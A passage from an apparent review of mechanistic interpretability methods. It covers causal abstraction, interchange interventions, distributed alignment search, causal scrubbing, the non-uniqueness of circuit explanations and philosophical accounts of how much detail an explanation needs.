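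But to set S1 to true in this circuit, the experimenter has to change K1 and also replace the rule for K2 with one that checks only the second pair. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but recognise that many people would deny that it solves the task this way. If researchers allow any recoding, nearly every algorithm that gives the right answers will count as implemented, so most researchers allow only rotations or other linear changes.

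### Interchange intervention accuracy

Researchers rarely find an exact match in a network trained on a complicated task, so they measure how often the two levels agree. The interventions they use, called interchange interventions, patch activations from one input (the source) into a run on another (the base). They do the same to the corresponding variable in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these paired experiments that end with the same output:

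IIA = matching outputs / interventions tested

Even small tasks allow many such interventions. With three possible shapes in each of four positions, the equality task has 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 of a base and two sources. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues provide code that confirms a perfect match for their hand-built network.

A high IIA can make an alignment look closer to correct than it is, as the AND network shows. Before the rotation, matching H1 with the first input gives the right output for 15 of the 16 combinations of base and source, an IIA of 94%. But a network that always answered False would match the algorithm on 12 of the 16. The alignment fails only on the patch from (1, 1) into (0, 1), one of the four combinations where the algorithm outputs True.

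A perfect IIA for every variable shows only that the network and the algorithm give matching outputs after swaps between real inputs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) interprets it as showing that all possible interventions have the same effect in both, which is too strong. Suppose someone adds to the equality algorithm a variable for whether the first number is prime, gives it no influence on the answer, and matches it with a unit that the network never uses. Swapping in the value of either one from another input changes no output, so the score stays perfect even if the unit has nothing to do with prime numbers.

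A perfect score also doesn't show that the network has already computed a variable at the place where the researcher intervenes. If a layer only stored copies of the first two numbers and later layers did the comparison, replacing both copies would have the same effect on the final answer as changing S1.

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to find rotations like the one in the AND network. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer and the number of dimensions that each variable may occupy. The search then works as follows:

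1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and rotate the layer's activations in both runs.
2. Replace the chosen dimensions of the base activations with those from the source.
3. Rotate the result back and run the rest of the network.
4. Compare the output with what the algorithm produces under the matching intervention.
5. Adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeat with other inputs.

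Only the rotation changes during the search. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried this on networks trained on hierarchical equality rather than built by hand. Each network had three layers and represented each object by a random vector. All of them solved the task perfectly, even for objects they had not seen in training. The table gives the best IIA in the first layer for three algorithms. Guessing would score about 0.50. The brute-force search tried groups of adjacent neurons, and the last column uses the neurons closest to the directions DAS found.

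| What the algorithm stores | DAS | Brute-force search | Closest neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

All three algorithms solve the task, so ordinary accuracy cannot distinguish them. The first fits the network perfectly once a rotation separates its variables, while the third hardly fits better than chance. The DAS scores are the best of three searches and come from the same data that DAS used to find the rotations, so they may be too high. In the second layer, the best score for storing both relations was only 0.67. The network may have largely combined the relations by then, or it may have stored them in a form that a rotation cannot separate.

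Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested whether the first layer had computed equality or had only stored the objects. They searched inside the dimensions for "the first pair matches" for a smaller set that identified the first object. The best score was 0.51, so the network seemed to store the relation itself.

The same check gave a different result in BERT, an older language model from Google. BERT was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. For example, if a man is talking in a taxi, he is talking in a car. The algorithm checks whether the first word entails the second and reverses the answer if the sentences contain a negation. DAS again found a perfect match, in the ninth layer. But the dimensions for "the first word entails the second" split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with a score of 0.98. These dimensions stored the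 two words rather than the entailment relation between them, and later parts of BERT could still work out how the words were related.

A flexible search might also find structure that training did not put there. To test this, Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but it did in networks whose hidden layer was far larger than their 16-dimensional input. They take these results as evidence that DAS does not create new behaviour from random structure, but the results also make a high score less impressive when the search has many dimensions to choose from.

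DAS originally required a separate search for each number of dimensions a variable might need. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns this number along with the rotation, and applied it to Alpaca, a much larger language model than BERT. Both versions can miss variables that networks store nonlinearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols, where a vector's direction stores the symbol and its length stores the symbol's position. They knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly.

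### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a way to test a high-level model by making only replacements that, according to the hypothesis, should change nothing. Interchange interventions, by contrast, usually change a high-level variable and check whether the output changes as predicted.

Suppose someone proposes the equality algorithm for the hand-built network, and the input is (1, 2, 5, 5). The first pair does not match, so causal scrubbing may replace U1 and U2 with their values on (9, 4, 7, 7), where the first pair doesn't match either. The units go from 0 and 1 to 5 and 0, Y becomes 0.05, and the answer is still "different". Causal scrubbing would not use the units' values on (3, 3, 7, 7), because S1 is true there. An interchange intervention could use them, and the test would be whether the answer changes to "same".

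The method works backwards from the output. For each activation that matters under the hypothesis, it picks a random input that gives the corresponding high-level variable the same value, then does the same for whatever feeds into that activation. Activations that don't matter under the hypothesis can take their values from any input. The hypothesis passes if the average behaviour stays the same after all these replacements.

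Redwood Research applied this to a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. They hypothesised that two attention heads check whether the string starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening brackets as closing ones, and that a third checks that no closing bracket comes too early. The hypothesis permits replacing the third head's output with its output on any other string that gets the same result on that check.

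A vague hypothesis passes causal scrubbing more easily. If someone claims that every detail of every activation matters, the test permits hardly any replacements and the behaviour survives. The result is therefore informative only if we also know how much the hypothesis allowed the test to replace. Redwood Research suggest starting with such a broad claim and gradually making it more specific. Because the method compares averages, errors in opposite directions can also cancel out.

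In another respect the test is stricter than ordinary interchange interventions, because it can send different replacements for the same activation along different routes. In the equality network, V1 might receive a first gap of 100 while V3 receives a first gap of 1. Both values mean that the first pair doesn't match, but V3 can no longer cancel the difference that V1 encodes, and the network may output "different" when neither pair matches. The units of the second layer can receive different gaps only if the hypothesis treats them as separate steps. If it treats the whole layer and the output as a single step, all the units receive the same gap.

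Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing never intervenes on the high-level model, which is used only to select the replacements. They therefore group it with ablation. If a hypothesis passes, the differences it treats as irrelevant do not affect the network's behaviour, but the test does not directly check what the remaining differences do.

### What an abstraction can leave out

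An exact abstraction is a complete causal explanation only in the limited sense that it gives the right result for any intervention it describes. This is most of what Woodward asks of an explanation, since the high-level model shows what would have happened if things had been different. But the abstraction merges or drops most causes, and V4 shows that it can also leave out relevant components.

Causal abstraction often gives a result similar to that of Strevens's procedure. Starting from all the activations on (1, 2, 5, 5), he would weaken the premises until they specified only that the first pair doesn't match and the second does, which are the values of S1 and S2. Both methods drop the actual numbers because other numbers would have led to the same answer.

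But Strevens explains one event at a time, whereas an abstraction has to work for every input and intervention in its range. The difference matters when a network contains a backup. Suppose an input x turns on both A and B, and E is on if either is on. On Strevens's account, an explanation of why E is on can cite A and leave out B. The table compares three high-level models of this system when x is on.

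| Intervention | Network | E depends only on A | E depends on A or directly on x | A and B are one variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | E on | E on | E on | E on |
| Turn A off | E on | E off | E on | Not covered |
| Turn A and B off | E off | Not covered | Not covered | E off |

The model in which E depends only on A fails. The next model succeeds because its direct link from x to E carries B's effect. The last one also succeeds, but it hides the redundancy by merging A and B into a single variable, and it doesn't specify what happens when only one of them changes. An abstraction therefore can't simply leave out a backup, as an account of one event can, but it can merge the backup into a larger variable.

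Strevens's procedure also selects one level of detail, because it removes whatever the result doesn't need. Causal abstraction doesn't select a level. Every network has itself as an exact abstraction, and also a table that links its inputs directly to its outputs. The equality algorithm is less detailed than the network and more detailed than the table, but nothing in the definition makes it a better explanation than either. The theory provides a test for a proposed explanation, but someone still has to decide which variables are worth including.

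Researchers also disagree about how strict the test should be. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, bring the main definitions into one mathematical framework and report that there is no consensus on when to use each. They add a stronger condition, that each mechanism in the high-level model correspond to its own arrangement of low-level mechanisms. Constructive abstraction can hold without this correspondence, because it requires only that the two models respond alike to interventions.

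### When the match is only approximate

Millière and Buckner note that interpretability research on large language models aims in practice for approximate abstraction. To measure how good an approximation is, researchers must choose which interventions to test and how often, how to score the difference between two results, and how to combine the scores. IIA scores each result as right or wrong and takes the average. Another measure takes the largest error, which suits researchers who need a guarantee more than a good typical result.

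Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give an example in which the detailed model adds two whole numbers. The coarse model uses only multiples of ten, so it computes 17 + 25 as 10 + 20 = 30, while the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. If every last digit is equally likely, the average error is 4.5.

The coarse model gets 55% of sums exactly right. It is off by ten on the other 45%, where the last digits add up to ten or more, because it cannot represent the carried digit. Its average error is therefore 4.5, although no single sum is off by that amount. The score would also be 55% if the same number of errors occurred at random, so an approximate abstraction needs an account of where it fails as well as how often.

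The equality algorithm has the same problem outside the range where it is exact. On (1, 2, 1, 301), neither pair matches, so the algorithm outputs "same". But the gaps are 1 and 300, Y is 1.01, and the network outputs "different". S1 and S2 can't explain the network's output, because they have the same values on (1, 2, 3, 4), where the network outputs "same". The sizes of the gaps explain it, but S1 and S2 don't record them. A finer model that keeps a and b as numbers would be exact for every input.

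Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a similar choice and give reasons for sometimes preferring the simpler model, even though one could see the finer model as the correct explanation and the simpler one as merely convenient. The simpler model may predict better across many cases. If a larger system treats the network's exceptions as errors and tends to correct them, the simple algorithm describes the behaviour that those corrections move the network towards. It also lets us say that the network misrepresented a pair, whereas a model that includes every exception leaves nothing to count as a mistake.

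These are good reasons to use the simple algorithm to explain the cases it gets right, but it doesn't explain the exceptions. The answer on (1, 2, 1, 301) counts as an error because it differs from what the algorithm would have given, but the cause of the error is that one gap was 300 times the other.

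## When several explanations pass the same tests

Two quite different algorithms can match a network equally well on every intervention that researchers try. A network can also contain more than one circuit that reproduces its behaviour. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions leave only one set of values for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in a similar sense, that is, whether only one explanation of a behaviour passes the field's usual tests.

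### Every explanation of a tiny network

They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is 1.

One search strategy, "where-then-what", is to find a circuit and then work out what it computes. Méloux and colleagues deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons with logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 such labellings, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

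The other strategy, "what-then-where", picks an algorithm and then looks for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 algorithms for XOR that a network of this depth could contain, and tested two of them by hand:

- P = "A or B", Q = "not both A and B", answer = "P and Q"
- R = "A but not B", S = "B but not A", answer = "R or S"

They found 159 ways to match these algorithms to neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm. But the algorithms have different difference-makers. On the input (1, 0), P and Q are both true in one algorithm, and making either one false would change the answer. In the other, R is true and S is false, so the answer depends on R alone.

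Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the counts, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that classified handwritten digits as zeros or ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

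Some of this variety is trivial. The search kept every combination that worked, so a circuit with a useless extra connection can count separately from the same circuit without it. Two circuits that each compute XOR on their own don't contradict each other either, unless someone calls one of them *the* mechanism. The labellings are more troubling, because they assign different roles to the same neurons. Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

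### When any algorithm fits

The 159 matches used groups of neurons. Researchers who allow themselves to recode a layer's activations first have many more ways to find a match. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if they allow every reversible recoding, any algorithm for a task matches any network perfectly, given five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
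2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
3. At every layer, and for each possible answer, some activations would make the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, but earlier work suggests it rarely does.

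The proof builds the algorithm into the alignment map. Suppose we number the inputs. By the second assumption, a layer's activations identify the input, so a recoding can give the layer new coordinates that each record the input's number. The input determines the value of every variable in the algorithm, so we can read each variable from its own coordinate.

Suppose a researcher runs input 7 and patches in one coordinate from input 12. That coordinate now encodes input 12, while the rest still encode input 7. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so we can choose which activations it becomes when the researcher converts the coordinates back. We choose activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and there are enough of them for every mixture to get its own, which keeps the recoding reversible. The same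 construction works layer by layer. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, since the map needs perfect information about both the network and the algorithm.

The theorem shows only that such maps exist, so they also tested whether the maps could be learned. They returned to the hierarchical equality task, which is to determine whether two pairs show the same relation. With linear maps, the algorithm that stores whether each pair matches fitted much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones. With nonlinear maps, it fitted almost perfectly in every layer. The most complex map even reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights, compared with about 50% for guessing.

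They also tested Pythia language models on IOI, with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm picks the answer using one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA.

| Pythia model | Can it do the task? | Match with a nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, all sizes | No | Perfect |
| Trained, 31 and 70 million parameters | No | Possible, but less accurate |
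| Trained, 160 and 410 million parameters | Yes | Near-perfect |

The theorem doesn't cover these results because the untrained models don't meet its fifth assumption. These models can't do IOI, so they can't be using the algorithm to do it, and the learned map must be supplying much of the computation. Perfect IIA from such a map is therefore no evidence about how a trained model works.

Some wrong matches were still hard to learn. For the equality algorithm that stores only the first object, IIA stayed near 50% whichever map Sutter and colleagues used. They attribute this to the limited capacity of their nonlinear maps, since the networks seem to retain the first object.

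### An old argument about rocks

Philosophers had met a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to run a program. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that, on a simple view, almost anything runs almost any program. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states. If we pair each state, in order, with a state of some program, the rock has gone through the program's steps. These are called triviality arguments because they imply that, on the simple view, it is trivial to say that a brain or a computer runs a particular program.

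David Chalmers answered that a mapping has to do more than label one series of events. Each of the program's parts must correspond to a part of the system, and those parts must affect one another as the program requires, including in situations that never arise. The rock fails because its parts would not have changed as the program requires if the program had received another input.

Causal abstraction has requirements like these, and the theorem shows that they are not enough if any mapping is allowed, so Geiger, Harding and Icard consider it an even stronger triviality argument. But it is narrower in one way because it covers only networks that already give the right answers. If GPT-2 small does IOI, the theorem implies that every algorithm for IOI that fits inside it is equally "there", but it doesn't imply that GPT-2 small plays chess.

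### Allowing only linear maps

The theorem relies on highly irregular maps, so an obvious response is to allow only the usual linear ones. One reason to do this is that neurons and attention heads begin by taking weighted sums of their inputs, so they can easily read information that earlier layers store linearly. The restriction also gave more sensible results in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. As the 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do IOI, while the most complex map scored nearly 100% throughout. Sutter and colleagues say it is intuitively appealing to treat this as evidence for linear maps, but they can't justify doing so formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may be learning part of the task.

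*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that rotations can also go wrong. For example, it adds a neuron that nothing else in the model uses, then considers a direction halfway between that neuron and the direction that carries grammatical number.

To see the problem, call the activation along the number direction N and the idle neuron's activation D. Swapping in the halfway coordinate from another sentence gives:

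new N = old N + ½ × (difference in N + difference in D)

Suppose N is 1 for plurals and −1 for singulars, and D always happens to equal N. Patching from a plural sentence into a singular one then changes N from −1 to −1 + ½ × (2 + 2) = 1, so the model switches to a plural verb, as predicted. The map gets a perfect score, although half of its "number variable" is D, a neuron that does nothing. If D instead tracks an unrelated fact, the same swap can make the verb depend on that fact, although the intact model never uses it.

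Ablating D alone would expose the mistake, because nothing would change. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues more generally that exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine where in a network each variable is. Single ablations can therefore correct a causal abstraction, but they can mislead if D is a backup rather than an idle neuron.

A linear restriction could also exclude true explanations. Researchers concluded that a GPT model trained on the board game Othello stored the board nonlinearly. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found a linear representation by describing each piece as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. Whether a map is linear can therefore depend on the variables the researcher chooses, and failing to find a linear map doesn't prove that the network lacks the information.

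### Asking for more than a match

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion because anyone who has the map can set the algorithm's variables one at a time and get the predicted output, which is the sort of control that Woodward's theory of explanation requires. They therefore treat a match under any reversible recoding as implementation in a minimal sense, but deny that every true claim of implementation explains much. For one fixed behaviour of one network at one time, they find it hard to imagine what more anyone could demand.

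One could demand a reason to prefer one algorithm to another. If every suitable network implements every algorithm for its task, then the claim that GPT-2 small crosses out repeated names implies only that it gets the answers right and is big enough. Control over patched runs also doesn't show that the algorithm's variables had anything to do with the answer in an ordinary run. To build the theorem's map, we must already know what the algorithm outputs after every patch and which activations would produce that output, so the map guarantees the right result for a patched run.

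Geiger, Harding and Icard also want prediction, especially on inputs that were not used to find the match. Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on new sentences when the names had appeared in training, but IIA was low when the names were new. Requiring generalisation therefore rules out at least some of the maps that work like an answer key. However, failure to generalise counts against the particular map rather than the algorithm, since a different map might have worked on the new names.

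In many cases, several explanations still meet this demand. The XOR network has only four combinations of inputs, apart from small amounts of noise, and the tests covered them all, so its 45,543 labelled circuits have no further cases of XOR on which they could disagree. The map with the idle neuron also generalises, as long as D keeps copying N. Someone also has to decide how different the new inputs should be. New names seem a fair test of an IOI explanation, but a failure on sentences in French might just mean that the model handles French differently.

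### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Nobody can list every circuit in a large model, but researchers can repeat a search and compare the results. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, did this with a copying task. The model sees five random words, a sixth word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and has to produce the sixth. The task was the same in all five conditions. Four drew their words from different frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and the fifth was a mixed control.

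A search method called ACDC, run on five Pythia models with three separate samples for each condition, produced 75 circuits. ACDC removes connections one by one if replacing their values with those from a corrupted input barely changes the output.

The middle columns of the table give the share of connections that two circuits had in common, out of all the connections in either. For the last column, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one condition. They then compared how much this improved accuracy in that condition and in other conditions.

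| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Benefit elsewhere, relative to own condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 81% |
| 160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 93% |
| 410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% |
| 1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 94% |
| 1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 97% |

In the largest model, a circuit for rare words and one for common words differed in most of their connections, but circuits from two samples of equally common words differed almost as much. The first difference therefore doesn't show that the model copies rare and common words in different ways. The "rare-word" connections also helped with common words nearly as much as with rare ones. In the four larger models, swapping the residual stream at the last position between sentences from different frequency bands made the output follow the source sentence at least 94% of the time.

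The circuits weren't perfectly interchangeable. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the rarer words scored 92.1% on the more common words, but circuits from the more common words scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, because the rare-word circuits had more connections. Their explanation fits the results of a second task, subject–verb agreement, where rare-word circuits were not consistently larger and the pattern mostly reversed. Even so, a circuit that loses a fifth of its accuracy on rarer words is a worse account of how the model copies them.

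To check that their methods could detect separate mechanisms, they trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised pairing after another. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used attention for copying and MLPs for recall. The circuits for copying and recall shared only 21% of their connections, and the connections specific to one task did not help with the other.

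Each of the 75 circuits also seemed necessary. Removing the circuit and keeping everything else reduced accuracy to 0.0% in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six. Different circuits can all pass this test if they share an indispensable part. Suppose again that E comes on when A is on and at least one of B and D is on. The circuits {A, B} and {A, D} each turn E on by themselves, and removing either one turns E off, because both contain A. So the result shows that each circuit contains something indispensable, but it doesn't show that every connection in the circuit is indispensable.

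It also counts against a complete second copying mechanism that shares nothing with the first, since that would have survived the removal. This evidence is stronger in the 1.4B model, whose circuits contained about 3% of the connections, than in the 70M model, whose circuits contained about 31%, because removing that many connections might break almost any behaviour.

### Redundancy, loose tests and different descriptions

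Bayat Makou and colleagues consider three sources of the variety they found. The search may be unstable, several minimal circuits may do the same job, or the model may contain several independent pathways. They have direct evidence for the first two, but say that getting it for the third would require ablating several circuits in a targeted way.

If the network is redundant, as in the example with B and D, then both circuits are correct and neither includes every cause. An account of all the causes combines them. Someone who wants only difference-makers has to choose which causes count. On Strevens's account, A, B and D would all qualify, because each appears in some pared-down explanation. Keeping only what the circuits share leaves only A, which can't turn E on by itself. Similarly, in the 1.4B Pythia model, the connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits'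 accuracy, but adding those found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the gap.

Other explanations pass only because a test is too weak. The map with the idle neuron passes every interchange intervention but fails a single ablation. Circuit scoring can be too lenient in a similar way. Many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of each component in a circuit, including those the search rejected. Scoring the shared connections this way raised their accuracy by 85 percentage points in the 1.4B model. In such cases a stricter test should rule out some explanations, though nobody knows how many of the 85 XOR circuits would remain.

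Some rival explanations are the same explanation in different words. Sutter and colleagues' algorithm for IOI checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Another algorithm could check whether the repeated name is the first or the second, which is close to the information that Wang and colleagues found heads passing along in GPT-2 small. In sentences with two names, the results of these checks always match, so no swap between such sentences can distinguish the algorithms. The two XOR algorithms do differ, because R and S record which input is 1, while P and Q have the same values on (1, 0) and (0, 1).

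Non-uniqueness is a problem for both sides of the debate about explanation, at least to some extent. Someone who accepts the weights and the record of a forward pass as a complete explanation has only one explanation, because the record is the same whoever writes it down. But as soon as they summarise it, they have to choose among circuits and algorithms. The question of whether certain components make a difference also has one correct answer if it specifies the components, the replacement values and the behaviour. Non-uniqueness casts doubt only on the further claim that no other components make the same difference.

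## How the purpose of an explanation sets the detail it needs

True explanations of the same behaviour can differ greatly in detail. The philosopher Stephen Yablo gives the example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else, and that pecks at a scarlet tile. He used it to argue for proportionality, the principle that a good description of a cause contains enough detail to account for the effect and no more.

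A description can also be too vague. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, compares three explanations of the pigeon's pecking, assuming that the pigeon would also have pecked if tickled or offered food.

| The pigeon pecked because | Problem |
|---|---|
| the tile was scarlet | Suggests that a crimson tile would not have worked |
| the tile was red | None |
| the tile was red, or someone tickled the pigeon, or someone offered it food | Leaves open which of these happened |

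### The objection that finer is always better

On Woodward's interventionist account, an explanation is better the more what-if questions it answers. Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, objects that fundamental physics would then always give the best explanation. Suppose a gas expands into a larger container and its pressure changes. Someone could explain the new pressure by following every molecule, or by citing the law that relates pressure, volume and temperature. Woodward had claimed that the law shows when the pressure would have been different and the molecular account does not. Weslake answers that the molecular account already contains this information, since physicists get it by applying that account to many possible starting states.

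In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2014) makes the same complaint about early interventionism and argues that adding proportionality doesn't help. A variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan, meets Woodward's (2010) definition of proportionality because the pigeon pecks at one colour and not the other. If we also require the variable to cover every way of making the pigeon peck, the best explanation becomes the long one about tiles, tickling and food.

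Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, replies that an explanation has to display its answers, not just imply them. For example, Richard Feynman said in the mid-1950s that he did not understand superconductivity, although he had helped create the theory that governs electrons. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later explained superconductivity by showing what it depends on.

This reply works less well for neural networks. Anyone with GPT-2 small's weights can run an intervention and see the result almost immediately. But each run shows the effect of only one intervention, and Woodward wants an explanation to show the pattern across many.

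Woodward also explains when a coarse description is good enough. Suppose that coarse variables X and fine variables Y both affect a result E. Y is conditionally irrelevant to E if, once we fix X, no change to Y that is compatible with X affects E. For example, once we fix a gas's temperature and volume, the exact motions of its molecules almost never matter to its pressure. In such cases, he considers the coarse explanation no worse than the fine one, though he doesn't claim that it is better. A list of the pigeon's responses to every shade would describe the pecking as fully as "red" does.

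Whether a detail is conditionally irrelevant depends on the question we ask. In the hand-built equality network, once we fix whether each pair matches, the exact numbers (from 1 to 200) no longer affect the network's answer, but they still affect what happens when someone ablates unit V4.

Woodward and Blanchard also reply to the long explanation about tiles, tickling and food. Woodward points out that an experimenter can change the tile without tickling the pigeon, so these are separate variables. Merging them hides the fact that a blindfold would block the effect of the colour but not of the tickling. Blanchard adds that "the tile was red" identifies a change that would have been enough to prevent the pecking, whereas the long explanation only implies that removing all three causes would have prevented it.

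### How omitting detail can add information

*Should Explanations Omit the Details?* (Bradley 2018) divides an explanation into a base, which states what happened, and a link, which connects that to the result. Suppose Bob coughs during a concert and annoys the conductor, who would have been annoyed by anyone's cough. The link "If anyone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" is more informative than "If Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed", because it covers more cases. But the base "Bob coughed" is more informative than "Someone coughed". The most informative explanation therefore mentions Bob in the base and leaves him out of the link.

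The same division into base and link works for the small AND network. On input (1, 1), the base is the values H1 = 0.60 and H2 = 1.28, and the link is the rule that the network answers True whenever H1 and H2 sum to more than 1.8. A record of the forward pass can supply the base, but someone still has to work out the rule.

Bradley warns that some high-level terms lose information. If "poison" means anything that disturbs an organism, "poison causes death" conveys less than "cyanide causes death". Similarly, "the component that promotes the right name raised that name's logit" conveys very little.

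On Bradley's account, however, adding any true detail to the base makes the explanation more informative, so the account doesn't identify which details someone needs. The details they need depend on what they want to do with the explanation.

### Explaining one output

Suppose that E is on whenever A is on, and also whenever B and D are both on.

| Prompt | A | B | D | E | E after ablating A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
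| 1 | On | On | Off | On | Off |
| 2 | On | On | On | On | On |
| 3 | Off | On | On | On | On |

On prompt 1, "A was on" is enough to explain why E was on rather than off. Someone explaining only this output doesn't need to know about the incomplete route through B and D.

How much detail an explanation needs depends on the contrast that the person asking has in mind. A cause can be relevant to that contrast and still not explain it adequately. In *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, Potochnik gives the example of Laura, who has a gene variant that makes people more likely to start smoking under social stress. Citing the variant alone doesn't explain why she started, because it leaves out the stress. Likewise, naming one attention head that adds slightly to the model's preference for "Mary" explains very little of that preference.

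### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Predicting E on new prompts requires knowing when A, B and D come on, which takes information about more prompts but often less detail about each one. Potochnik considers a cup of coffee that is at 70 degrees Fahrenheit because it has stood for hours in a room at that temperature. This explanation omits how hot the coffee was and how it lost its heat, but it applies equally well to a glass of cold tea. A minute-by-minute record of the coffee cooling might not show that the tea would reach the same temperature.

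In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether causal variables inside language models help with such predictions. They tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly on tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. One method checked whether the model still used the expected variables, and another predicted correctness from the variables' values. On inputs unlike those used to develop the predictors, both methods did better than methods based on features chosen without regard to causal role.

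This is good evidence that a few well-chosen variables can be enough for prediction without a full account of the network. But predicting whether an answer will be correct is easier than predicting which wrong answer the model will give. Researchers also had to find the variables for each task first.

### Changing the behaviour

Someone who wants to turn E off needs to know which intervention will work across the relevant prompts. Ablating A alone turns E off only on prompt 1, while ablating A and B together turns it off on all three. An engineer can do this without knowing what either component represents.

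Knowing where a network processes a fact may not help an engineer change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, edited facts in different layers of the language model GPT-J and compared the results with causal tracing, a denoising test that many researchers had used to locate facts. The tracing results barely predicted which layer would be best to edit. This may be because tracing shows where restoring an activation brings back the old answer, while an edit only has to produce a new answer and could do so by overriding the old one elsewhere.

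Later work suggests that localisation can help with editing if it identifies the right step. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compared edits to components located mainly by their effects on the output with edits to components that look up the fact. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the format of the question changed, and the facts they removed were harder to restore. So the 2023 result counts against using causal tracing to choose where to edit, but not against every use of causal knowledge.

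Joshi and colleagues propose that different tasks also need different degrees of precision about a network's variables:

| Task | What the researcher has to identify |
|---|---|
| Sorting inputs into two classes | The activations up to any reversible linear recoding, which keeps the classes separable by a straight boundary |
| Steering the model towards a concept | The group of dimensions that the concept occupies |
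| Editing an item of knowledge | Each individual variable, unmixed with others |

The proposal leaves open how much precision is enough in practice, but it helps explain why a description might be precise enough to steer a model successfully and still too coarse for editing it.

### Showing that no other route exists

"Nothing except A can produce E" is a claim about an absence, whereas "A produces E" is about something that happens. The claim about absence means that, for every input in some range, E stays off without A, whatever the other components do.

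A list of difference-makers from single ablations cannot support this claim. A researcher who tests just prompts 1 and 2 will find only A, because the other route is incomplete on prompt 1, and on prompt 2 E stays on when any one component is removed. Prompt 3 would reveal B and D, but a researcher who has never seen such a prompt can't tell whether the other route is absent or just unused. Each successful ablation shows that one component matters somewhere, but no number of these results entails that everything outside the list is harmless.

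Joshi and colleagues want researchers to rule out the alternatives within a defined class of mechanisms before calling a set of components *the* mechanism. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. They sorted claims partly by verbs such as "encodes", which researchers may use loosely, so the figure measures ambiguous wording more than error.

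Removing A and then searching for anything that turns E back on gives better evidence. The search should include unusual prompts and combinations of components, because ablating one component at a time can miss redundant causes. But even if the researcher finds nothing, E may still have another cause.

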